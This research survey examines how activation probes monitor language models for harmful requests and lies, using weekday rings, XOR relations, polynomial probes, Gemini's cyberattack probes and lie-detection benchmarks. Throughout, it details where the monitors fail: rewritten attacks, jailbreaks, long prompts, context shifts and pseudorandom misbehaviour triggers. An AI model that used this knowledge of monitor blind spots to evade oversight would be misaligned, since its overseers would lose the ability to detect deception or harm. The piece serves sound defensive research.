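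When seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the vectors from the center to some but not all of them never sum to zero, because seven is prime, but the sum can come close. If a monitor is meant to flag Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the difference between the mean of those days and the mean of the rest is only a quarter as long as it would be for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. It points toward Wednesday, so Tuesday and Thursday wrongly score higher than Monday and Friday.

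### A relation between two angles

Some questions depend on two angles. Suppose a monitor has to flag prompts in which a starting day plus a number of days lands on Saturday. Let a be the angle of the starting day and b now be the angle of the number of days, and suppose the activation represents both angles on a torus with coordinates cos a, sin a, cos b and sin b.

Seven of the 49 combinations of starting day and number land on Saturday. Each starting day and each number appears once among those seven, so their average is at the centre of both rings. The other 42 have the same average, and *LEACE* proves that when the averages are equal, no trained linear probe does better than a constant prediction. The same holds for continuous angles a and b that are uniform and independent. Whether a + b equals a target t is independent of a alone and of b alone, so the answer has zero correlation with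 each of the four coordinates.

A degree-two probe, which may also multiply pairs of coordinates, reads the answer exactly:

cos(a + b − t) = cos t (cos a cos b − sin a sin b) + sin t (sin a cos b + cos a sin b).

This equals 1 when the sum hits the target and is at most 0.62 for any other day.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, measured the simplest case of such a relation. They placed two artificial yes-or-no quantities at random in a 64-dimensional space and tested how well probes could detect whether the two were equal. Linear probes were right 50.1% of the time and full degree-two probes 100%. The data lay in a plane within the 64-dimensional space, so the extra dimensions did not help the linear probes.

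The cancellation also requires every combination to be about equally common. Lee and Kondor tested a monitor for mismatches, where a model complies with a risky request or refuses a harmless one. A mismatch is the XOR of risk and refusal, yet a linear combination of the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.976 for a degree-two combination. The linear combination would have scored 0.5 on a perfectly balanced XOR, so the four cases were probably uneven in number or in how clearly they scored.

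A model may also compute the relation on its own. Llama 3.1 8B combines the day and the number in layer 18, and the answer forms its own ring a few layers later. A monitor that reads those later layers only needs to pick out one arc of that ring.

### What extra dimensions change

All these failures depend on the activations lying on a flat ring or a torus in its simplest form. In real activations, the averages for the seven days almost certainly do not lie exactly in a plane. If the averages are affinely independent, meaning that none lies in the flat subspace through the others, a linear probe can in principle separate any group of them from the rest, including Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Six weights and a constant are enough to give each of the seven averages any chosen score.

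How easily a linear probe can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days depends on how far the days extend beyond the plane. A wave with three cycles per week accounts for 84% of the variation in the labels for this split, but only 12% of the variance between days in the invented table of word counts used earlier to derive the weekday ring. With vectors built from that table, the widest gap a linear probe can leave is 0.39 for this split, compared with 0.71 for Tuesday to Thursday, so the probe can tolerate only about half as much noise.

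A linear probe that can read the extra waves is equivalent to a higher-degree probe on the flat ring. Since cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1, access to the two-cycle wave is equivalent to using a degree-two probe, and likewise for faster waves. Lee and Kondor tested what degree is needed by placing 2N points around a circle with alternating labels. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while probes of degree N were at least 98.5% accurate on new points. Monday, Wednesday and Friday form three separate arcs, so separating them from the other days requires a degree-three probe on a flat ring, or a linear probe with access to the three-cycle wave.

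A curved concept can even be easier to monitor than a straight one. If a quantity z runs along a straight line from −1 to 1, a threshold can flag high values or low ones, but not the middle alone. If the line bends into the parabola (z, z²), a monitor that flags points whose second coordinate is below 0.25 catches exactly the values of z between −0.5 and 0.5. The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku works in a similar way, since single directions respond to limited ranges of the count.

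Curvature alone therefore does not make a linear monitor fail, but missing training values can, even when a perfect probe exists. Suppose the concept is again Monday, Wednesday and Friday, but the training data contain only Wednesday as a flagged day and Saturday as an unflagged one. On the ideal ring, the resulting probe gives Tuesday 0.78, Thursday 0.43, Monday 0 and Friday −0.43. With a threshold at zero, it wrongly flags Tuesday and Thursday, misses Friday and leaves Monday on the boundary. Adding dimensions does not fix this, because the training data still do not determine how to classify the other days.

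A linear monitor can also fail when a layer has too few dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe how many dimensions a layer needs before a decoder can recover every combination of active features. This requirement grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once for a single linear map, but roughly in proportion to that number for a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation. A linear monitor may therefore miss a concept in a crowded layer that still holds enough information to recover it.

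Relations between properties, such as XOR, may not be an obstacle for a linear monitor in high dimensions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that a network may make them linearly readable by accident. If the network represents property A slightly differently when property B is present, a linear probe could use that small, systematic difference.

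Accuracy on XOR can mislead, since a probe that computes only "A or B" is right on three of the four combinations. When another commenter tried to replicate the finding on a different model, probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each property but reached at most 75% on their XOR, no better than "A or B".

Accidental XOR directions can also make probes fail. If B never varies in the training data, the probe can't distinguish A from the XOR of A and B, so it gives weight to both. If B changes after deployment, the XOR part of the score reverses, and the monitor keeps working only if the direction for A is stronger than the XOR direction.

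### Shifts from the surrounding text

A fixed threshold also relies on the ring staying in place. When Gupta and colleagues ran natural text through Llama 3.1 8B, the ring moved enough that activations for the same day had a scatter of 0.65 ring radii, compared with 0.23 without the shared shifts.

We can estimate the effect on a monitor by assuming that the scatter is Gaussian and equal in every direction within the plane. A scatter of 0.65 then means a standard deviation of 0.46 along any one direction. A shift of that size towards Wednesday raises Tuesday's score from 0.62 to 1.08, above Wednesday's usual score of 1. The table gives the calculated error rate for the days nearest the threshold, which is set in the middle of the gap.

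| Days flagged | Error with scatter of 0.65 | Error with scatter of 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 34% | 12% |
| Saturday and Sunday | 23% | 2% |
| Tuesday to Thursday | 18% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the monitor misses a third of Wednesdays and flags a third of Tuesdays and Thursdays. If all days are equally common, just over half of its alarms are false.

These rates apply to a probe confined to the plane of the ring. A probe trained on the full activation would probably do better. If the context also shifts the activation in directions outside the plane, the probe can weight those directions to cancel part of the shift within it. It can learn such weights only from training text with varied contexts, so a monitor trained on a single template may look accurate but fail on ordinary prose.

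Gupta and colleagues also observed that contexts change the size of the ring. If the radius halves, Wednesday scores 0.50, which is less than Tuesday scores on a full-sized ring. A monitor that combines two linear probes into an angle avoids this problem because the angle does not depend on the radius. It is still vulnerable to shifts, because they change the angle.

### A code that linear probes miss

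Linear probes fail to read some information in the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, which store each token of a sequence at a different magnitude. In a toy version of this code, the network adds the first token's vector at full size, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16, and so on. The later tokens add up to less than 0.67, so the first one dominates and the network can identify it. The network then subtracts that token's vector, which leaves the second one dominant, and repeats the process.

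In networks with 64 units, a linear probe decoded the whole sequence with 1% accuracy, a small nonlinear probe with 4%, and a probe designed to remove one token at a time with 97%. Replacing a linear monitor with a generic nonlinear one may therefore improve accuracy very little if the new probe does not match how the network encodes the information.

The onion code appeared in small networks that had to distinguish 30 symbols at nine positions with only 64 units, and that received their own output back at each step, which made the peeling possible. A linear probe reached 89% when Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without that feedback, and 99% when they kept the feedback but used 1,024 units. They did not test transformers, and they point out that an onion code suits reading a sequence in order but not looking up an arbitrary item. Still, they suggest that language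 models are under similar pressure because they have to fit an enormous number of features into comparatively few dimensions.

### How complex a probe should be

Lee and Kondor give a theoretical reason to start with simple probes and add complexity in fixed steps. They prove that if two models give every output the same score on every input, and their activations and output weights span all the dimensions, then their final-layer activations differ only by an affine map, which can stretch, rotate, shear and shift the space. Whether a family of probes can read a property should therefore not depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems a model uses. They also require the possible probe scores to form a space with finitely many adjustable coefficients, so that the probe cannot learn the task itself. The only families that meet both conditions are polynomials up to a fixed degree,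 with linear probes as degree one.

This is a good argument against arbitrary choices such as keeping only a few products of individual coordinates, because a change of coordinates turns those products into many others. It is a weaker argument against small neural networks, which also satisfy the coordinate condition because their first layer can absorb an affine map. The theorem excludes them because the sum of two such networks is generally not another network of the same size. The low-rank quadratic probes that Lee and Kondor recommend are not closed under addition either. The symmetry is also proved only for the final layer, whereas monitors often read earlier ones.

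Those low-rank probes have far fewer coefficients than a full degree-two probe, which would need about 6.4 million on Qwen2.5-7B. Lee and Kondor could not finish training a full probe at 768 dimensions. The simplest low-rank version multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear term. One such product is enough for an XOR, but the question about a + b needs two.

Training linear probes for simple properties and then fitting a low-rank probe to their scores gave the best results. The test was to detect whether a subject and a verb agreed in number, as "dogs" and "run" do. Across three small Pythia models, a linear combination of the scores had an AUROC of 0.73–0.76, a full degree-two combination 0.82–0.87 and a low-rank one 0.90–0.96. The full version overfitted its training data. But the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the model could not have computed their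 agreement. The experiment therefore shows how to combine separate readings, but it doesn't show that linear probes would miss such a relation in a single activation.

On a simpler property, whether a word is singular or plural, the full degree-two probe did no better than the linear probe in Pythia-70M (0.917 against 0.919). For the weekday ring, the corresponding approach is to train one linear probe for the cosine and one for the sine, then apply a small nonlinear rule to the two scores. A monitor could then flag Monday, Wednesday and Friday even on a perfectly flat ring, with little more computation than two weighted sums, provided its designer knows the ring is there.

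## Curved and topological monitors tested on harm and deception

The failures worked out for the weekday ring matter for safety only if concepts such as harmful intent or lying have a similar geometry. Researchers have used harmful requests and lies to test monitors more flexible than a linear probe. On one benchmark of harmful requests, a more flexible probe beat a linear one by an average of 0.9 points out of 100 across four models. On lies, a similar probe did better than a linear one in one model and worse in another. None of these tests identified a curved safety concept, and simpler explanations fit many of the cases that monitors miss.

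### How Google DeepMind monitors Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind drew on this work for the monitors it now runs on Gemini. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the request.

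The monitor has to turn the activations of all the tokens in a prompt into a single score. The simplest design applies a linear probe to each of the n tokens and averages the results:

(w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n.

If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene before the model answers. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by minimizing a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

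Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and conversations, then tested on different material. Some test prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged over 900,000 tokens. Others put a harmful request inside a known jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's safety training.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
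|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Nonlinear probe, attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Nonlinear probe, attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Probe designed by automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% |

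Averaging over all tokens fails on long prompts because it dilutes the evidence. A 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only 1/9,000 of the average. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected passes each activation through a small neural network, takes a weighted average within every ten-token window, and keeps the highest result. This probe and the one from the automated search both had accuracy comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro as judges. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

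The selected probe differs from the plain linear one in both its pooling (how it combines tokens) and its nonlinearity. The second and third rows of the table help separate their effects. A linear probe with different pooling missed only 1.7% of the attacks in long prompts, while a nonlinear probe that still pooled over the whole prompt missed 87.9%. Pooling therefore determined whether a monitor could find a short attack in a long text.

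Nonlinearity may have reduced false alarms. The linear probe that scored conversations by their highest running average flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe. But Kramár and colleagues trained that linear probe on plain averages and changed the pooling only afterwards, which could explain the false alarms by itself. Their main comparison does not include a linear probe trained with short windows from the start, which would settle the question.

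Combining monitors gave the best results. When the probe passed its least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either monitor alone, although the error bars overlapped. All the monitors were vulnerable to deliberate attacks. When another model rewrote attacks to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

### Polynomial probes on harmful requests

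Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, isolate the effect of nonlinearity better, because all their probes read the same average activation z. Their polynomial probe computes

b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each later term raises a weighted sum of the activation to a power, so the squared terms can read relations such as XOR. Oldfield and colleagues trained one degree at a time and froze the earlier terms. A monitor can therefore stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and compute the rest only for uncertain prompts.

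They trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 prompts labelled harmful or harmless, and tested on a separate set of 1,700. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Small neural network | Degree-five polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
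| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points, averaging 0.87. For Gemma, it used about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for a linear probe.

Part of the polynomial probes' advantage over linear probes was specific to the training data. The gain averaged 1.3 points on prompts held out from the training set. In Qwen, it fell from 1.85 points on those prompts to 0.04 on the separate test set. Both kinds of probe scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on the held-out prompts, so the change of data affected performance far more than the shape of the boundary did.

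Results on three other datasets were more favourable, though they come from only one layer of Gemma. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the linear probe had an F1 score of 46.3 and the polynomial 57.7. The polynomial caught more toxic prompts (82.2% against 78.7%) and flagged fewer acceptable ones (8.0% against 12.5%), so a shifted threshold cannot explain the improvement. Both scores were low partly because the probes flagged crude or sexual prompts that ToxicChat labels as acceptable. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the F1 score rose from 66.3 to 69.0. The polynomial caught all 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, while the linear probe missed two.

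Oldfield and colleagues cite the weekday circles as one reason to go beyond linear probes, but their probe's gains are not evidence of a curved concept. The polynomial probe helped most with particular categories of harm, and was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for private information about individuals and on requests involving stereotypes. A nonlinear boundary can help with such categories by enclosing several separate groups of prompts, even if no curve connects them. Averaging over tokens could also hide a real curve, because if a prompt's tokens were spread around a ring, their average would fall near its centre.

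Nonlinear probes had even less of an advantage in a test on 15 models. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained linear probes and small neural networks on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. Both were nearly perfect on new prompts from the same sources. On reworded prompts, both had a median AUROC of 0.809, where 0.5 is chance.

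The researchers allowed each monitor as many false alarms as the model made by refusing harmless prompts. At that threshold, the nonlinear probe caught 36.0% of the harmful prompts and the linear probe caught 31.5%. But among classifiers given only a numerical summary of the text, nonlinear ones also did better than linear ones, catching 34.9% compared with 32.7%. Some of the probe's gain may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the geometry of the model's activations.

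### Different kinds of lies

Lies are a harder test because a monitor trained on one kind of lie has to recognize others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained seven types of probe on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four sets of lies that models had told in other situations. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe and a quadratic version of Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial, both applied about two-thirds of the way through the model.

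| Kind of lie | Mistral 24B, linear | Mistral 24B, quadratic | Gemma 27B, linear | Gemma 27B, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model's own identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful scenario | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous fact | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

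Averaged over all conditions, the quadratic probe scored lower than the linear probe in Mistral (0.42 versus 0.47) and higher in Gemma (0.54 versus 0.49). Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. A probe restricted to two dimensions, one for truth and one for whether a sentence is negated, performed about as well as the linear probe in both models.

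The scores near 0.12 are more informative than scores near 0.5 would be, because the probe consistently ranked honest replies above lies. It had therefore learned a pattern that reverses in the new setting. Reversing the probe's output would work there, but only for someone who already knew which kind of lie to expect.

The same experiments suggest that curvature is not the main problem, because a linear probe could distinguish lies from honest replies when its training examples matched the test. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a linear probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. Its average AUROC was 0.93 in Mistral and 0.77 in Gemma. It had the extra advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive.

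In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the lies about hazardous knowledge and found that 125 of the 139 lies from Llama-3.3-70B were denials of knowledge. A rule that only checked whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. But many honest replies used exactly the same sentence as the lies, and the rule cannot tell them apart.

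The researchers looked for a difference between lies and honest denials using 120 questions written by Claude Opus, 60 that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same scripted denial after every question, so it was a lie only for the answerable ones, and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. The resulting direction separated lies from honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third.

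A lie of this kind therefore requires both knowing the answer and denying it. Only one of the four combinations of these properties is a lie, so a linear probe can separate it from the rest, which may be why a sum of two directions could work as a detector. Lies about whether a statement is true are different because the model lies if it affirms what it believes false or denies what it believes true, which is an XOR of belief and assertion. A quadratic probe could help there, unless the model has already computed the mismatch.

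At a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors Al Zami and colleagues compared caught even half of the lies in any model.

### Eleven directions for refusal

A safety concept can have many dimensions without being curved. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful or criminal requests, of tasks the model cannot perform, and of questions that lack necessary information. For each kind, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 32 harmless prompts from the average for 32 prompts that call for a refusal.

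In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53° to 66°), though several pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for impossible or incomplete requests.

This pattern does not suggest a ring. Directions spread around a flat ring would include nearly opposite pairs, with cosine similarities close to −1. Even three directions at 60° to one another, a cosine similarity of 0.5, do not fit in a plane. If every pair of the 11 directions had a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, their tips would all be equally far apart. Every edge and triangle would then appear at the same scale, and the barcode would contain no loop.

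The similarities also partly result from the method. Ten of the 11 directions use harmless prompts from the same pool, so they are computed by subtracting the same average, or nearly the same. If the averages for the refusal categories and the harmless prompts were all perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the harmless average from each of the others would give directions with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 between any two. The typical values are therefore weak evidence for a shared component of refusal, while the two clusters are better evidence that the differences have some structure.

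If each kind of request has its own direction, a monitor could use a separate linear probe for each and raise an alarm when any probe's score passes its threshold. This rule is nonlinear, but its boundary is made of flat pieces. A neural network or polynomial probe could learn a similar rule, which is another reason it might beat a single linear probe even if the concept's geometry isn't curved.

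Joad and colleagues' method could not have found a curve within one kind of refusal, because subtracting two averages always gives a straight direction. The probe comparisons did not test for one either, since they measured how well a boundary separates two labels. To find a curved safety concept, researchers would need graded labels, such as ratings of how dangerous each request is. They could then check whether the activations follow a curve as the rating rises.

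### Barcodes of whole batches

Researchers can use persistent homology to look for structure without such labels, but its output usually describes a set of prompts. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used it to follow four models during fine-tuning. They trained each model to be more helpful, more harmless, or both. At every checkpoint, they ran the same 750 prompts and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token. At a given layer, these activations formed a cloud of 750 points, and they computed barcodes for its components and loops.

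Malhotra and colleagues reduced each barcode to 41 numbers, such as counts of bars and averages of their lengths. Fay and colleagues had used the same numbers to study language model activations in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025). To measure the change between checkpoints, Malhotra and colleagues computed the Wasserstein distance between successive loop barcodes, which is roughly the smallest total adjustment that turns one set of bars into the other.

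The loops changed most near the beginning of training. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, more of the change occurred in the first third of training than when the researchers shuffled the checkpoints. The three training goals were indistinguishable during this early burst (p = 0.92) but differed by the end.

Simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre and its total variance, also detected the early burst, but they returned to their baseline while the loop barcode kept changing. Three of the four models refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout, so the barcodes recorded changes that the refusal rate did not show. But the models' next-word probabilities also changed. Malhotra and colleagues did not link any loop to a concept, and many of the loops may be noise.

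These summaries cannot show whether a single request is harmful, because one request gives one point, and every single point has the same barcode, one component that never ends. A developer could use a batch summary to detect that fine-tuning has rearranged a model's activations, or that this week's traffic differs from last week's. The summary would not identify the prompts responsible, and it might not reveal a small number of harmful ones. If seven of 750 prompts were harmful, they would account for only about 1% of the component bars.

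A long prompt could provide its own point cloud, with one point per token, but the barcode would probably also depend on the prompt's length and topic. Using persistent homology before deployment would be more practical. If researchers found a loop and established that it represented a safety concept, they could fit a circular coordinate to it. The monitor would then compute each new activation's angle and distance from the loop, without computing a new barcode for every request.

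### Wording and the choice of token

Whether monitors miss a harmful request depends partly on how explicitly it is worded. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests. Each request came in three versions with the same intent, ranging from indirect to blunt. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

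For the indirect versions, a linear probe on Gemma-4-31B caught 67% of the requests that the model refused, but only 21% of those it answered. A more flexible probe that learned which tokens to attend to caught 71% and 22%, respectively. The extra flexibility barely improved detection of the answered requests, where a monitor is most useful because the model has not already refused.

Karne also measured how far each request lay along a direction for harmfulness in the model's activations. Refused requests averaged 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations above harmless ones, depending on the wording. Answered requests averaged only 1.2 to 1.5 above, below the 2.1 threshold of a monitor that uses this direction. Their lower position along this straight line is enough to explain why the monitor missed them, without any curve, although measuring only that line cannot rule out that they also moved in some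 other direction.

Changing the training data helped more than changing the probe. Karne fine-tuned a separate text classifier on all three versions of each request and matching harmless prompts. Its detection rate on the requests that the original model answered rose from 24% to 89%.

Mishra and colleagues found a related problem with the position at which a probe reads activations. At the end of the user's request, the activations mostly reflected how harmful the request sounded, but just before the reply, they largely reflected the model's decision to refuse. A monitor that reads the later position may look accurate while missing many harmful requests that the model is willing to answer.

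A monitor that reads only one token position can also miss evidence from earlier in the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last token of plain harmful and harmless prompts. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests, but fewer when the same requests were inside jailbreaks.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught from the last token | With a probe 16 times as wide | From the sequence of tokens |
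|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 78.0% | 98.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 87.6% | 97.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 55.7% | 97.0% |

A wider probe did not reliably help. In every missed jailbreak where Doda could locate the original harmful request, the probe scored high at that request and low at the end of the prompt. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the probe also scored high on at least one token in every harmless prompt of a difficult test set. Flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high therefore caught all the jailbreaks but also flagged all those harmless prompts.

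The last column comes from modeling how activations change from token to token. Doda reduced the activations to 64 principal components and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Such models describe a sequence as switches between a few states. The monitor classified each new sequence by which model gave it the higher probability. False alarms fell from 23–36% with the last-token probes to 6–15%. Doda presents this as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor, but it shows that much of the information the last-token probes missed was available earlier in the prompt.

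### Can a nonlinear probe generalize?

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that nonlinear probes cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose a model misbehaves only on certain inputs, and the rule that selects them is as complex as a pseudorandom function. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a function's outputs from random ones. A flexible probe could memorize the training examples, but it could not predict misbehaviour on new inputs better than chance, because that would distinguish the function's outputs from random ones.

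The argument is convincing for a monitor that has access only to the prompts. It looks doubtful for one that uses activations, because the model itself has to apply the rule to misbehave. Once a layer has computed whether an input meets the rule, a probe may be able to read the result there without learning the rule, as with XOR in the small transformer described earlier.

As Haralambiev acknowledges, it is also an open question whether training ever produces rules this complex. He accepts that nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the rule is simpler. His broader warning that a flexible probe can fit its training data without generalizing does not depend on cryptography. For example, the polynomial probe's gain in Qwen almost vanished on the separate test set.
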